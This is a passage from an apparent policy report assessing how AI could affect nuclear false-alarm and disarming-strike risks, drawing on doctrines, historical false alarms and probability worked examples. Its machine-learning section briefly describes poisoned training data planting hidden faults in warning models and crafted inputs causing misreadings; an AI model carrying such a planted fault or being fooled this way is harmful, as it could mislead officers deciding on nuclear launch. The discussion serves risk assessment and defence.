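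Putin has been plainer about launching on warning. In October 2018 he told a conference in Sochi that Russia's concept was a "reciprocal counter-strike", meaning it would fire once it knew for certain that missiles were on their way. That depends on early warning, where Russia is weak. The last Soviet-designed warning satellites had stopped working by about 2015. Russia has since launched replacements, but outside trackers doubt that all of them still work. Its ground radars cover the approaches well but cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, roughly halfway through an intercontinental flight.

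Russia's partly automated Perimeter system is a response to the fear that a first strike would kill the leadership before it could order a launch. According to former Soviet officers, senior commanders would switch the system on during a crisis. It would look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as seismic shocks, flashes and radiation, and check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly over Russia broadcasting launch orders to any surviving missiles.

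On this account, a person still has to launch the missiles, and the system requires explosions on Russian soil, so a false radar track alone would not trigger it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Perimeter, thought the system made hasty launches less likely, because a leader who received an ambiguous warning could activate it and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. The danger is that sensors or communications might fail during a conventional war, leaving a few isolated officers to make a decision they were never meant to make alone. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty, but nobody outside the Russian government knows how much it has changed since.

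### China

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. For decades its forces fitted that promise. They were small and slow to fire, and the army kept most warheads in storage away from the missiles. Such a force is of little use for a first strike and cannot launch on warning.

China's forces have since changed much more than its promise has. In 2021 outside analysts found about 300 new silos, spread over three fields, in satellite images of northern China. The Pentagon estimated in its 2025 assessment that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the assessment also projected 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards what Chinese officers call an early-warning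 counterstrike, a form of launch on warning. As evidence it cites infrared satellites that can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three or four minutes. It also cites a December 2024 exercise in which Chinese crews fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession.

China's silos have two plausible explanations. China may want options beyond retaliation, including ways to pressure the United States in a war over Taiwan. It may also fear that American sensors, counterforce weapons and missile defences could combine to eliminate a small arsenal. An attacker would normally assign two warheads to each silo, so 300 silos could absorb 600 of the roughly 1,800 warheads that the United States can deliver promptly. The second explanation requires no change of doctrine, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. The Atlantic Council's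 *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) calls China's employment doctrine "opaque" and warns that this complicates American judgements about escalation.

An early-warning counterstrike is compatible with China's promise of no first use as long as the warning is correct. If the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating. For the false-alarm scenario, an assessor should therefore give the promise much less weight than the new satellites and silos. The promise counts for more in a scenario where Chinese leaders would have to choose deliberately to strike first. Even then, they could abandon it if they thought they were about to lose their forces.

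### The other six, and the size of the arsenals

| State | Estimated warheads | Declared position on first use |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | over 4,300 | May go first under listed conditions |
| United States | about 3,700 | No promise |
| China | over 600 | Promises never to go first |
| France | about 290 | No promise |
| Britain | about 225 | No promise |
| India | about 180 | Promises not to, with an exception for chemical or biological attack |
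| Pakistan | about 170 | No promise |
| Israel | about 90 | Does not admit having nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | about 50 | Claims the right to go first |

Mediafax's *NBC News* reports both the Russian figure and the American one, which is a Federation of American Scientists estimate from February 2026. The Chinese figure comes from Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, which lists more than 5,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia because it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The other figures are estimates for January 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

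**India and Pakistan** are so close that a missile could arrive within minutes, which leaves almost no time to check a warning. Pakistan has built a short-range missile, Nasr, to stop an Indian armoured advance, so it could use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war. India now stores some of its newer missiles in sealed canisters, possibly with the warheads already fitted, which would shorten the time India needs to fire them.

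**North Korea** passed a law in 2022 that calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy endangers its command system. The law is meant to discourage an attack on Kim Jong Un, but a mistaken belief that such an attack had begun could be enough to start a nuclear war.

**Britain** has only submarine-launched weapons and keeps one submarine on patrol at all times. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. So British leaders have little reason to fire on warning of an attack, before any warhead lands.

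**France** reserves the option of a single "final warning" strike to show an enemy that it has gone too far. In March 2026 President Macron said that France would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size, according to the VietNamNet news report *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Future estimates of the arsenal will therefore be less certain.

**Israel** publishes no doctrine at all, so an assessor has only its forces and its behaviour to go on.

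### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and required inspections and data exchanges. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

Almost nothing has replaced New START. Just after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, later described a situation with no treaty limits, no tacit understandings and no talks on new ones. If the six-month deal existed, it would have run out in August. Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a time, but Washington did not take up the offer because it did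 not want to restrict its own forces while China's were growing. China wants the two larger powers to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits.

On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met together for the first time, in Shenzhen. In a joint statement, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement contains no deadline, format or commitment to a treaty, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out. Kang reports that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. Such a mechanism would probably do more than a new warhead limit to stop a false alarm from becoming a war.

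A few Cold War agreements on preventing accidents remain in force, including one from 1971. They help governments avoid misreading each other's actions but don't limit weapons. Without inspections or shared data, each side must estimate the other's forces from satellites and spies, and cautious planners tend to estimate high. Better image analysis might therefore calm an arms race if it showed a government that its rival had built less than it feared.

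### The decision clock

Time pressure is the part of a doctrine that software could change most directly. The clock below gives illustrative timings, in minutes after launch, for an attack on American silos. They are based on flight times of 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and 15 minutes for a missile from a submarine fairly close to the coast. The real timings are secret and would vary with the attack and with where the president was.

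| Stage | Intercontinental missile | Closer submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missiles | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Warning officers assess and report | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| The conference assembles and the president joins | 5–8 | 5–8 |
| Briefing and decision | 8–22 | No time: the order is due at minute 7 |
| The Pentagon authenticates and sends the order | 22–24 | 7–9 |
| Crews verify the order and launch | 24–27 | 9–12 |
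| Safety margin for missiles to get clear | 27–30 | 12–15 |
| Warheads arrive | 30 | 15 |

The order to fire the silo missiles has to come at least eight minutes before the warheads arrive, because the last three stages before impact take that long. In an intercontinental attack, the president has 14 minutes for the briefing and the decision. Ground radars would pick up the warheads at about minute 12, so a president who waited for confirmation from a second kind of sensor would still have ten of those minutes left.

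In the submarine case, the deadline for the order comes a minute before the president joins the conference. Officers could save a little time by overlapping some steps, but in practice launch on warning is barely possible. If the submarine also fired at Washington, the president might spend those minutes being rushed to a helicopter.

Leaders of a country with poorer sensors have less time to decide. Suppose a Russian government without working satellites first saw intercontinental missiles on radar at minute 15. After the same six minutes of assessment and conferring, the president would join the discussion at minute 21, leaving one minute before the order was due at minute 22. If satellites reported the launch at minute 2 instead, the Russian president would have 14 minutes, like the American one, so better warning in Moscow would also make Americans safer.

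### Which minutes software could save

Software cannot lengthen a missile's flight, and it can do little to shorten the time the missile takes to climb above the clouds, where satellites can see it. It also should not rush the two-person checks in the launch centre. Any time saved would have to come from the other stages.

On generous assumptions, software that combines satellite tracks and checks the sensors for faults might cut the assessment from three minutes to one. Automatic calling and a ready-made summary might save a minute in assembling the conference, and preparing the order faster might save another. With these four minutes saved, the president would have 18 minutes instead of 14 in the intercontinental attack, and three minutes instead of none in the submarine attack.

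The second gain is more worrying, although it looks more valuable. A president with no time to launch on warning has to ride out the attack and decide afterwards. A modest improvement in speed that gives the president three minutes could create a rushed choice that did not exist before, because a launch becomes possible and someone will ask for a decision.

The last big gain in warning time gives some idea of how governments use extra minutes. In the 1960s American radars were expected to give about 15 minutes' notice of an intercontinental attack, and infrared satellites roughly doubled that in the early 1970s. In 1980 President Carter's directive on nuclear targeting kept the policy of not relying on launch on warning, but required planners to prepare the option for vulnerable land-based missiles. Some of the extra time had therefore gone into a plan for launching faster, partly because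 Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to threaten the silos. The extra minutes also gave officers longer to check a warning.

Staff may also use up the saved minutes by presenting more options, or an enemy may cancel them out by moving its submarines closer. Hays's hope for more time to confer and the Washington workshop's worry about hasty decisions are therefore both reasonable. Whether leaders keep the extra time depends largely on whether procedure sets an earliest time for the decision as well as a latest one. For example, a rule that nobody may order a launch before radar has confirmed the satellite report would prevent a faster plan from using up the saved minutes. The 2024 guidance tells the Pentagon to reduce any pressure to launch under attack, but the public version contains no such rule.

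### Is launch on warning a requirement?

Official American policy describes launch on warning as an option. The Department of Defense keeps the ability to fire during an attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of the present posture add that a president is not obliged to fire when sensors report incoming weapons.

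Critics doubt that a president would be as free to decline the option as official policy implies. General Lee Butler, who commanded American nuclear forces in the early 1990s, said after he retired that planners had tilted the whole process towards launching before the first warhead arrived, regardless of the policy. A president who is handed a list of prepared strikes and told that 400 missiles will be lost within minutes may take this as a recommendation to launch, even if nobody makes one. Critics argue that miscalculation is most likely when one person has to decide with only a few minutes' warning.

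The 400 silo missiles carry about one warhead each, together a little over a fifth of the warheads the United States can deliver promptly. One submarine on patrol carries around 90. Its warheads are smaller than the one-megaton weapons in McNamara's calculations, but several submarines could destroy any country's major cities. The United States could therefore give up launch on warning and lose little of its ability to retaliate.

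Damage limitation makes the silo missiles more valuable, because they can quickly strike whatever weapons an enemy has held back. A planner with that task has good reason to want to launch them before they are destroyed. If the Pentagon really does put less weight on damage limitation, the case for firing early is also weaker. The 2026 review is therefore relevant to the dispute, even though neither Colby nor Correll is reported to have mentioned launch on warning in Omaha.

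Supporters have two better arguments. The first is that an enemy who cannot be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos is less likely to try, even if the president privately intends to wait. The second is that a first strike might destroy the command system, leaving submarines at sea with no valid order to fire. The second argument is stronger, but communications more likely to survive an attack and clear rules of succession would reduce that risk more safely than a quick launch.

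The silo missiles would also keep some value without the option of firing them on warning. To destroy them, an attacker would have to use about 800 warheads, roughly half of Russia's deployed strategic force. A country can therefore give up that option and keep its land-based missiles.

None of this applies straightforwardly to Russia or China. Russia relies more on land-based missiles and less on submarines at sea, so it would lose a larger share of its retaliatory force by waiting, and Putin has described launching on warning as the core of Russian policy. China went without the ability to launch on warning for half a century and is now building it. In a false-alarm scenario, an assessor could reasonably assume that an American president is free to wait, but would need a specific reason to assume the same of a Russian president.

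## Testing the false-alarm scenario

A president who is free to wait still has to decide how far to believe an alarm. That should depend on the quality of the sensors and also on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the base rate or the prior.

### What an alarm is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a sensor system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and that in peacetime the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million such days, you would expect about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean about a 1% chance of attack.

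Now suppose a crisis is so grave that the chance of attack on any given day is 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and raise one false alarm. An alarm from the same equipment would now mean about a 99% chance of attack.

If q is the prior, d the share of attacks that the system detects and f its daily rate of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real is

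q × d / (q × d + (1 − q) × f).

The result is the leader's new value of p in the threshold model.

If a second system performs just as well and is independent of the first, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. When both report an attack in peacetime, the chance that it is real rises to about 99%. If the second system instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance rises only to about 2%.

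| What the systems report | Peacetime (prior of 1 in a million) | Crisis (prior of 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One system reports an attack | 1% | 99% |
| An independent second system agrees | 99% | over 99.99% |
| A second system that repeats half of the first one's false alarms agrees | 2% | 99.5% |
| An independent second system detects nothing | 0.01% | 50% |

If a second warning system detects nothing, the alarm is almost certainly false in peacetime, but in the crisis the odds are still even that it is real. The lack of a detection counts as evidence only once the second system has had time to detect an attack. For example, ground radars that show nothing at minute 5 of the decision clock provide no evidence, because they cannot yet see an intercontinental missile.

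An assessor weighing an alarm should ask what single fault could make all its sources wrong at once, rather than count the screens that show an attack. Two displays fed by one computer are a single piece of evidence. Two programs trained on the same recordings, or built on the same underlying model, may be little better, because both are likely to misread the same unusual input.

Real warning systems have given far more false alarms than the invented one. After a series of American alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and published *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. Four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and none led to a missile attack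 conference, which brings in the president. Four in 18 months is one every 137 days. At that rate, and with the priors used above, a threat assessment conference would mean about a 1 in 7,400 chance of attack in peacetime and a 58% chance in the crisis.

The prior probability of an attack during a crisis is the least well-supported number in the calculation. A daily chance of 1 in 100 would give a two-week crisis a 13% chance of ending in an attack, but nobody has the data to say whether that rate is right for any real crisis. Leaders may assume it is right out of fear alone, and so treat an alarm with a 1% chance of being real as almost certainly real.

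### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a full-scale Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had got into the live warning display. Newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an annotated set of declassified documents, NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

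The alarm was very convincing. The screens showed 1,400 missiles (the National Security Archive's later count) in the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It did not look like a local glitch, because several command centres saw it at once (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). But they were all looking at the same false data, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the attack was real.

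Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers meanwhile checked the raw satellite data and the radars, and neither showed an attack. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*; the Union of Concerned Scientists says six.

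A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to prove that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Early on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200, and a few minutes after that, 2,020 intercontinental missiles. SAC sent its bomber crews to start their engines.

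Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The senators decided that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognized the machines' error.

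*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, is less reassuring. NORAD gave an all-clear three minutes after the first false reading, yet the Pentagon's duty officer opened a conference 11 minutes later. NORAD again called the information false, but the officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference ten minutes after opening it. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, and the conference closed 32 minutes after the alarm began. The paper attributes this response to the checklists, which had no entry for a display that the operators did not trust.

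Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. SAC's crews started their engines again, even though everyone knew by then that the system produced false messages. According to a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), this time officers contained the alarm without convening a threat assessment conference.

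In the best-known story from these years, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call at 3 a.m. reporting that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when another call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June date, since that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. On either date, Carter slept through the alarm, and nobody had convened the conference at which he would have had to decide how to respond.

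Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the Archive summarises, thinks officials were too reassured by these episodes. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been worse, officers might have gone further. The base-rate calculation supports him, because the blank sensor readings that everyone found reassuring in June 1980 would have been less convincing during a crisis.

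### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's year-old satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked to the sensors like burning rocket engines. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) stress in *False alarm, nuclear danger* how tense relations were, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in command of the early-warning bunker, had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack. The system was reporting about five, and no radar had confirmed them, so he reported a false alarm.

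Accounts differ over how much depended on Petrov. An article in The Conversation says that he broke protocol by keeping the warning from his superiors. But the historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's conclusion straight away. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. But the Soviet Union had designed its forces mainly to absorb an attack and fire afterwards. Miles also argues that Soviet commanders thought an American strike unlikely, because otherwise they would have challenged such a quick dismissal of the warning.

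On 25 January 1995, Russian radars worked properly, but people misidentified the rocket they detected. Norway had launched it to study the northern lights, and its flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin activated his nuclear command system, according to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and the alert ended. Of the four cases, this is the only one known to have reached a national leader while it was under way. Yeltsin had the means to order a launch in front of him, but a single rocket at a time of low tension was weak evidence of an attack.

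None of the four alarms happened during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. These cases show that people can stop a false alarm when they have little other reason to expect war, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen when leaders expect one.

### Predicting an attack that has not begun

A prediction that an enemy is about to attack is harder to check than a missile warning, because it concerns the enemy's intentions rather than objects already in flight. Radar, or whether anything explodes, will show within minutes if a missile warning was right. If a predicted attack doesn't come, the prediction may have been wrong or the enemy may have changed its mind, and the people who made the prediction may never find out which.

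A prediction also affects the calculation differently from a sensor warning, because it changes the prior. Software that wrongly raised a government's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 would not cause a launch by itself. But when a sensor fault next triggered a warning, the government would put the chance of attack at 99% when the correct figure was 1%.

The Soviet Union tried to build such a system. Project RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was meant to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike. Soviet commanders had lived through the German invasion of 1941 and feared that accurate new American missiles could disarm them. According to Miles, the KGB and its allies saw RYAN mainly as research into using computers for intelligence analysis. A central computer would process far more reports than human analysts could, and fast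 enough to give warning.

The KGB drew up a list of indicators for its officers to watch. Some were military, such as faster maintenance of nuclear missiles or the distribution of protective suits to troops. Others included unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Warsaw Pact intelligence services argued for years about which indicators to include and how to weight them, and the final list of 292 was not ready until 1986.

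They had no data to settle the argument, because NATO had never launched a surprise attack. The reports that would have gone into the computer were also skewed. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that officers at stations abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it.

Gordievsky is also the main source for the claim that RYAN nearly helped to start a war. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Gordievsky said that an urgent KGB telegram he saw during the exercise led him to conclude that Moscow feared a real first strike. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack. The board described a cycle in which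 anxious leaders asked for more reports, which made them more anxious. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) also treats the autumn of 1983 as a dangerous nuclear confrontation.

Soviet forces showed real signs of alarm at the time. Some air bases in East Germany and Poland, and some missile sites, became more active. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of Air Force intelligence in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. He later became convinced that not raising it had narrowly avoided a war.

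Miles, who worked in East German, Czechoslovak and other archives, finds no sign that Soviet leaders considered striking first. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and wrote that the nuclear phase followed from its aims and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. The Warsaw Pact lifted its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, which would have been very unlikely if anyone had feared a disguised attack. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic business. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had still to be made.

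Miles has the better evidence on the main point, since most of the opposing case rests on Gordievsky's memory and on Western guesses about what Moscow thought. His evidence is not conclusive, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and many of Miles's witnesses were former Soviet officials who may have preferred to remember themselves as calm. Western records have also been slow to appear. A letter reproduced in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) was still correcting the dates of the exercise, using a newly released Air Force report.

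An assessor should therefore not cite Able Archer as a case in which software almost caused a nuclear war. RYAN was unfinished, and many of its intended users distrusted it. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, called it a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, said that American computers often reported flocks of geese or forest fires as Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet computers deserved the same scepticism. A modern version would process more reports and produce tidier forecasts, and people would probably trust it more, but it would still have no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to learn from.

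### What machine learning makes worse

The shortage of examples is less severe in missile warning. Warning satellites already match infrared signals to known missiles, and Agahi suggests that AI could make similar comparisons to check whether a warning is credible. Software can learn to recognize a rocket from the many recordings of test flights and space launches, but it has no recordings of a nuclear missile attack to learn from.

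In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the conference had ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. The sensors had correctly detected real missiles, but the officers needed to know where the missiles were going, which even a perfect launch detector would not have shown.

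Developers can train software on simulated attacks to make up for the lack of real ones, but the 1979 alarm was itself a simulated attack. Software trained this way might have classified the alarm as genuine with more confidence than any real event would produce, because the alarm would have matched the training data so closely.

A program can also misclassify inputs unlike those in its training data. That data may never have included sunlight reflecting off clouds at a particular angle, but a program that can only output "missile" or "no missile" will still give an answer. Petrov drew on a general idea of how a nuclear war would start, which a program trained only on sensor readings would lack.

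Software can also attach a misleading confidence score to its answer. Suppose developers train a program on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events. Unless they correct for this, its scores will be accurate only if attacks are as common as harmless events. A score of 99% would then mean about a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack with the peacetime prior used above, and about a 50% chance with the crisis prior. Any confidence score shown to a warning officer should therefore include the prior used to calculate it. It would be better for the software to report only how strongly the sensor data favour an attack, and for people who can be questioned about the prior to choose it.

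Testing cannot easily show that such software is safe enough. To be 95% confident that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, testers would need to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. They can go faster by replaying recordings, but those contain only conditions that have already occurred.

An enemy can also try to deceive the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that poisoned training data could plant hidden faults in a model, and that specially constructed inputs could make it misread warning data. A nuclear state has little reason to fake its own attack on an enemy that might fire back, so a fake attack is more plausible from a third party that wants two others to fight. A state planning a real attack would want to hide it, or to cause so many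 false alarms that officers stopped believing the system. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry in 1980 when they asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

### What it could make better

Distinguishing missiles from other objects more reliably would reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose AI cut the rate in the worked example from 1 day in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, or about one false alarm every 270 years. Each alarm in peacetime would then mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 1%, which would make it harder to dismiss. The change would still be a large gain in safety, provided that officers did not come to assume that a rare alarm must be real.

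AI could also help officers contradict a false report sooner, though the changes made after the June 1980 false alarm did not need machine learning. NORAD could not see what its own equipment was sending to the other command posts. A program that compared each outgoing message with the sensor data would have caught the error in seconds, and NORAD soon added something close to this. It also changed the format of the filler message, and SAC told its duty officer that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's reports with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. AI could add to these checks by detecting sensor faults, including ones that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

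Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect that using AI to merge data from many sensors will reduce false positives and confirm real threats faster. They also describe a safeguard in the American system, which issues an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected a threat. This rule protects well against errors like the Soviet one in 1983, when sunlight caused a satellite to report missile launches, but poorly against errors that arise after the sensors have reported, as in 1979 and 1980.

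Software that merges sensor data would also work at that later stage. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single mistake can appear on the screen as agreement between two sensors, which moves the case from the second row of the table towards the third. Officers can limit the danger by keeping a display of each sensor's raw output that bypasses the model, and by checking it before they report an attack. Raw data of this kind ended the 1979 alarm.

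These points allow a fairly strict test of the American false-alarm scenario, in which software mistakes a harmless heat source for missiles. If the supposed missiles came from Russian territory, radar would fail to find them at about minute 12, and on the illustrative clock the order would not be due until minute 22. For the error to last that long, at least one of three things would have to be true:

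- The same software also interprets the radar data, and repeats the mistake.
- The supposed missiles appear to come from a submarine so close that there is no time for a second check.
- Leaders are already so sure of war that a blank radar screen does not reassure them.

An assessor who cannot make a case for any of the three should reject the scenario. A version in which the false alarm occurs in Russia needs less support, because if Russia's satellites are not working, there is no second kind of sensor to check a mistaken radar report against.

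## Testing the disarming-strike scenario

A disarming strike is a first strike that destroys so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the enemy cannot retaliate effectively. If software found an enemy's hidden weapons, a government would expect to lose less by striking first, which would lower its threshold for doing so.

In the scenario set out earlier, American tracking leads Chinese leaders to doubt that their missiles and submarines would survive, and in a later crisis they fire first. Two claims here need separate tests. The first is that AI could make a disarming strike work well enough to be tempting. The second is that the target could come to fear such a strike, which might happen even if the software did not work.

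### From finding a launcher to destroying it

To destroy a missile on a truck, an attacker has to find it, identify it as a launcher and not a decoy or an ordinary lorry, track it until a weapon arrives, and hit it. Suppose that each of these steps works 95% of the time, provided that the earlier ones have worked. All four have to succeed, so the chances multiply: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 81%. Of 100 launchers, about 19 would survive on average. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this section that no source is named for.)

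Improving a single step has a limited effect. If AI made identification perfect and left the other three steps at 95%, the total would rise only to 86%. A total of 99.9% would require each step to fail no more than about once in 4,000 attempts.

A fifth step is confirming that a launcher is gone. Unlike a failure at the earlier steps, a failure here doesn't save the launcher, but it leaves the attacker unsure which launchers to strike again. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, so the surviving launchers could have fired long before a second salvo reached them.

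### How many launchers would survive

If the attacker destroys each launcher with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all n launchers is sⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
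| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

An attacker needs about a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher to have a 90% chance of destroying all 100. Small forces, such as North Korea's, are much more vulnerable.

Real failures would be correlated, because one network of sensors, and perhaps one identification program, would serve the whole attack. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system works as designed and destroys 99% of the launchers, and a 10% chance that an enemy trick, such as a new kind of camouflage, cuts the figure to 59%. The average is still 95%, with five survivors, but quoting only the average would hide two changes. The chance of no survivors rises from 0.6% to 33%, and there is now a 1 in 10 chance that about 41 launchers survive. With independent failures, even 13 survivors would be very unlikely.

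Strategists also disagree about how many weapons would have to survive a disarming strike for it to count as a failure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the dispute in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Most academics, they said, think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so great that destroying the rest would hardly matter. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

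American planners have worked to the second standard. In 1985, when the Soviet Union deployed a new missile on trucks, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons. According to an official history, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force, so 25 to 50 of every 100 launchers could survive. An assessor should ask whether a scenario needs an attacker who expects no retaliation or one who will settle for less of it. Only a very unusual government would start a nuclear war from peacetime expecting some retaliation, but a government that thought war was coming anyway might.

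### Silos, and the new era of counterforce

Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy in *The New Era of Counterforce*. They say states have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and keeping many of them, but that better accuracy has undermined hardening, better sensors are undermining concealment, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.

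*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary published by the Belfer Center, gives strong evidence on accuracy. It estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. It concludes that a plausible strike could eliminate 200 silos. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each silo and their failures were independent, an average of two silos would survive. With three warheads per silo, the chance that none survived would be about 82%.

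This part of the argument has little to do with AI, because the attacker already knows where the silos are. The defender might also launch its missiles on warning, before the attacker's warheads arrive.

Lieber and Press are more careful about hidden forces. They write that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", and that states can still deploy their arsenals in ways that protect them from a disarming strike. They expect the strongest states to manage this and weaker states with small arsenals to struggle. In *Correspondence*, an exchange with Lieber and Press in the journal International Security, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object that the original article gave no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable. The argument is therefore weakest for the United States.

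### What the United States could track in the Cold War

Austin Long and Brendan Green, the critics who thought damage limitation more feasible than Glaser and Fetter did, base much of their case on history. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), they argue that American intelligence on hidden Soviet weapons was far better than most experts believed.

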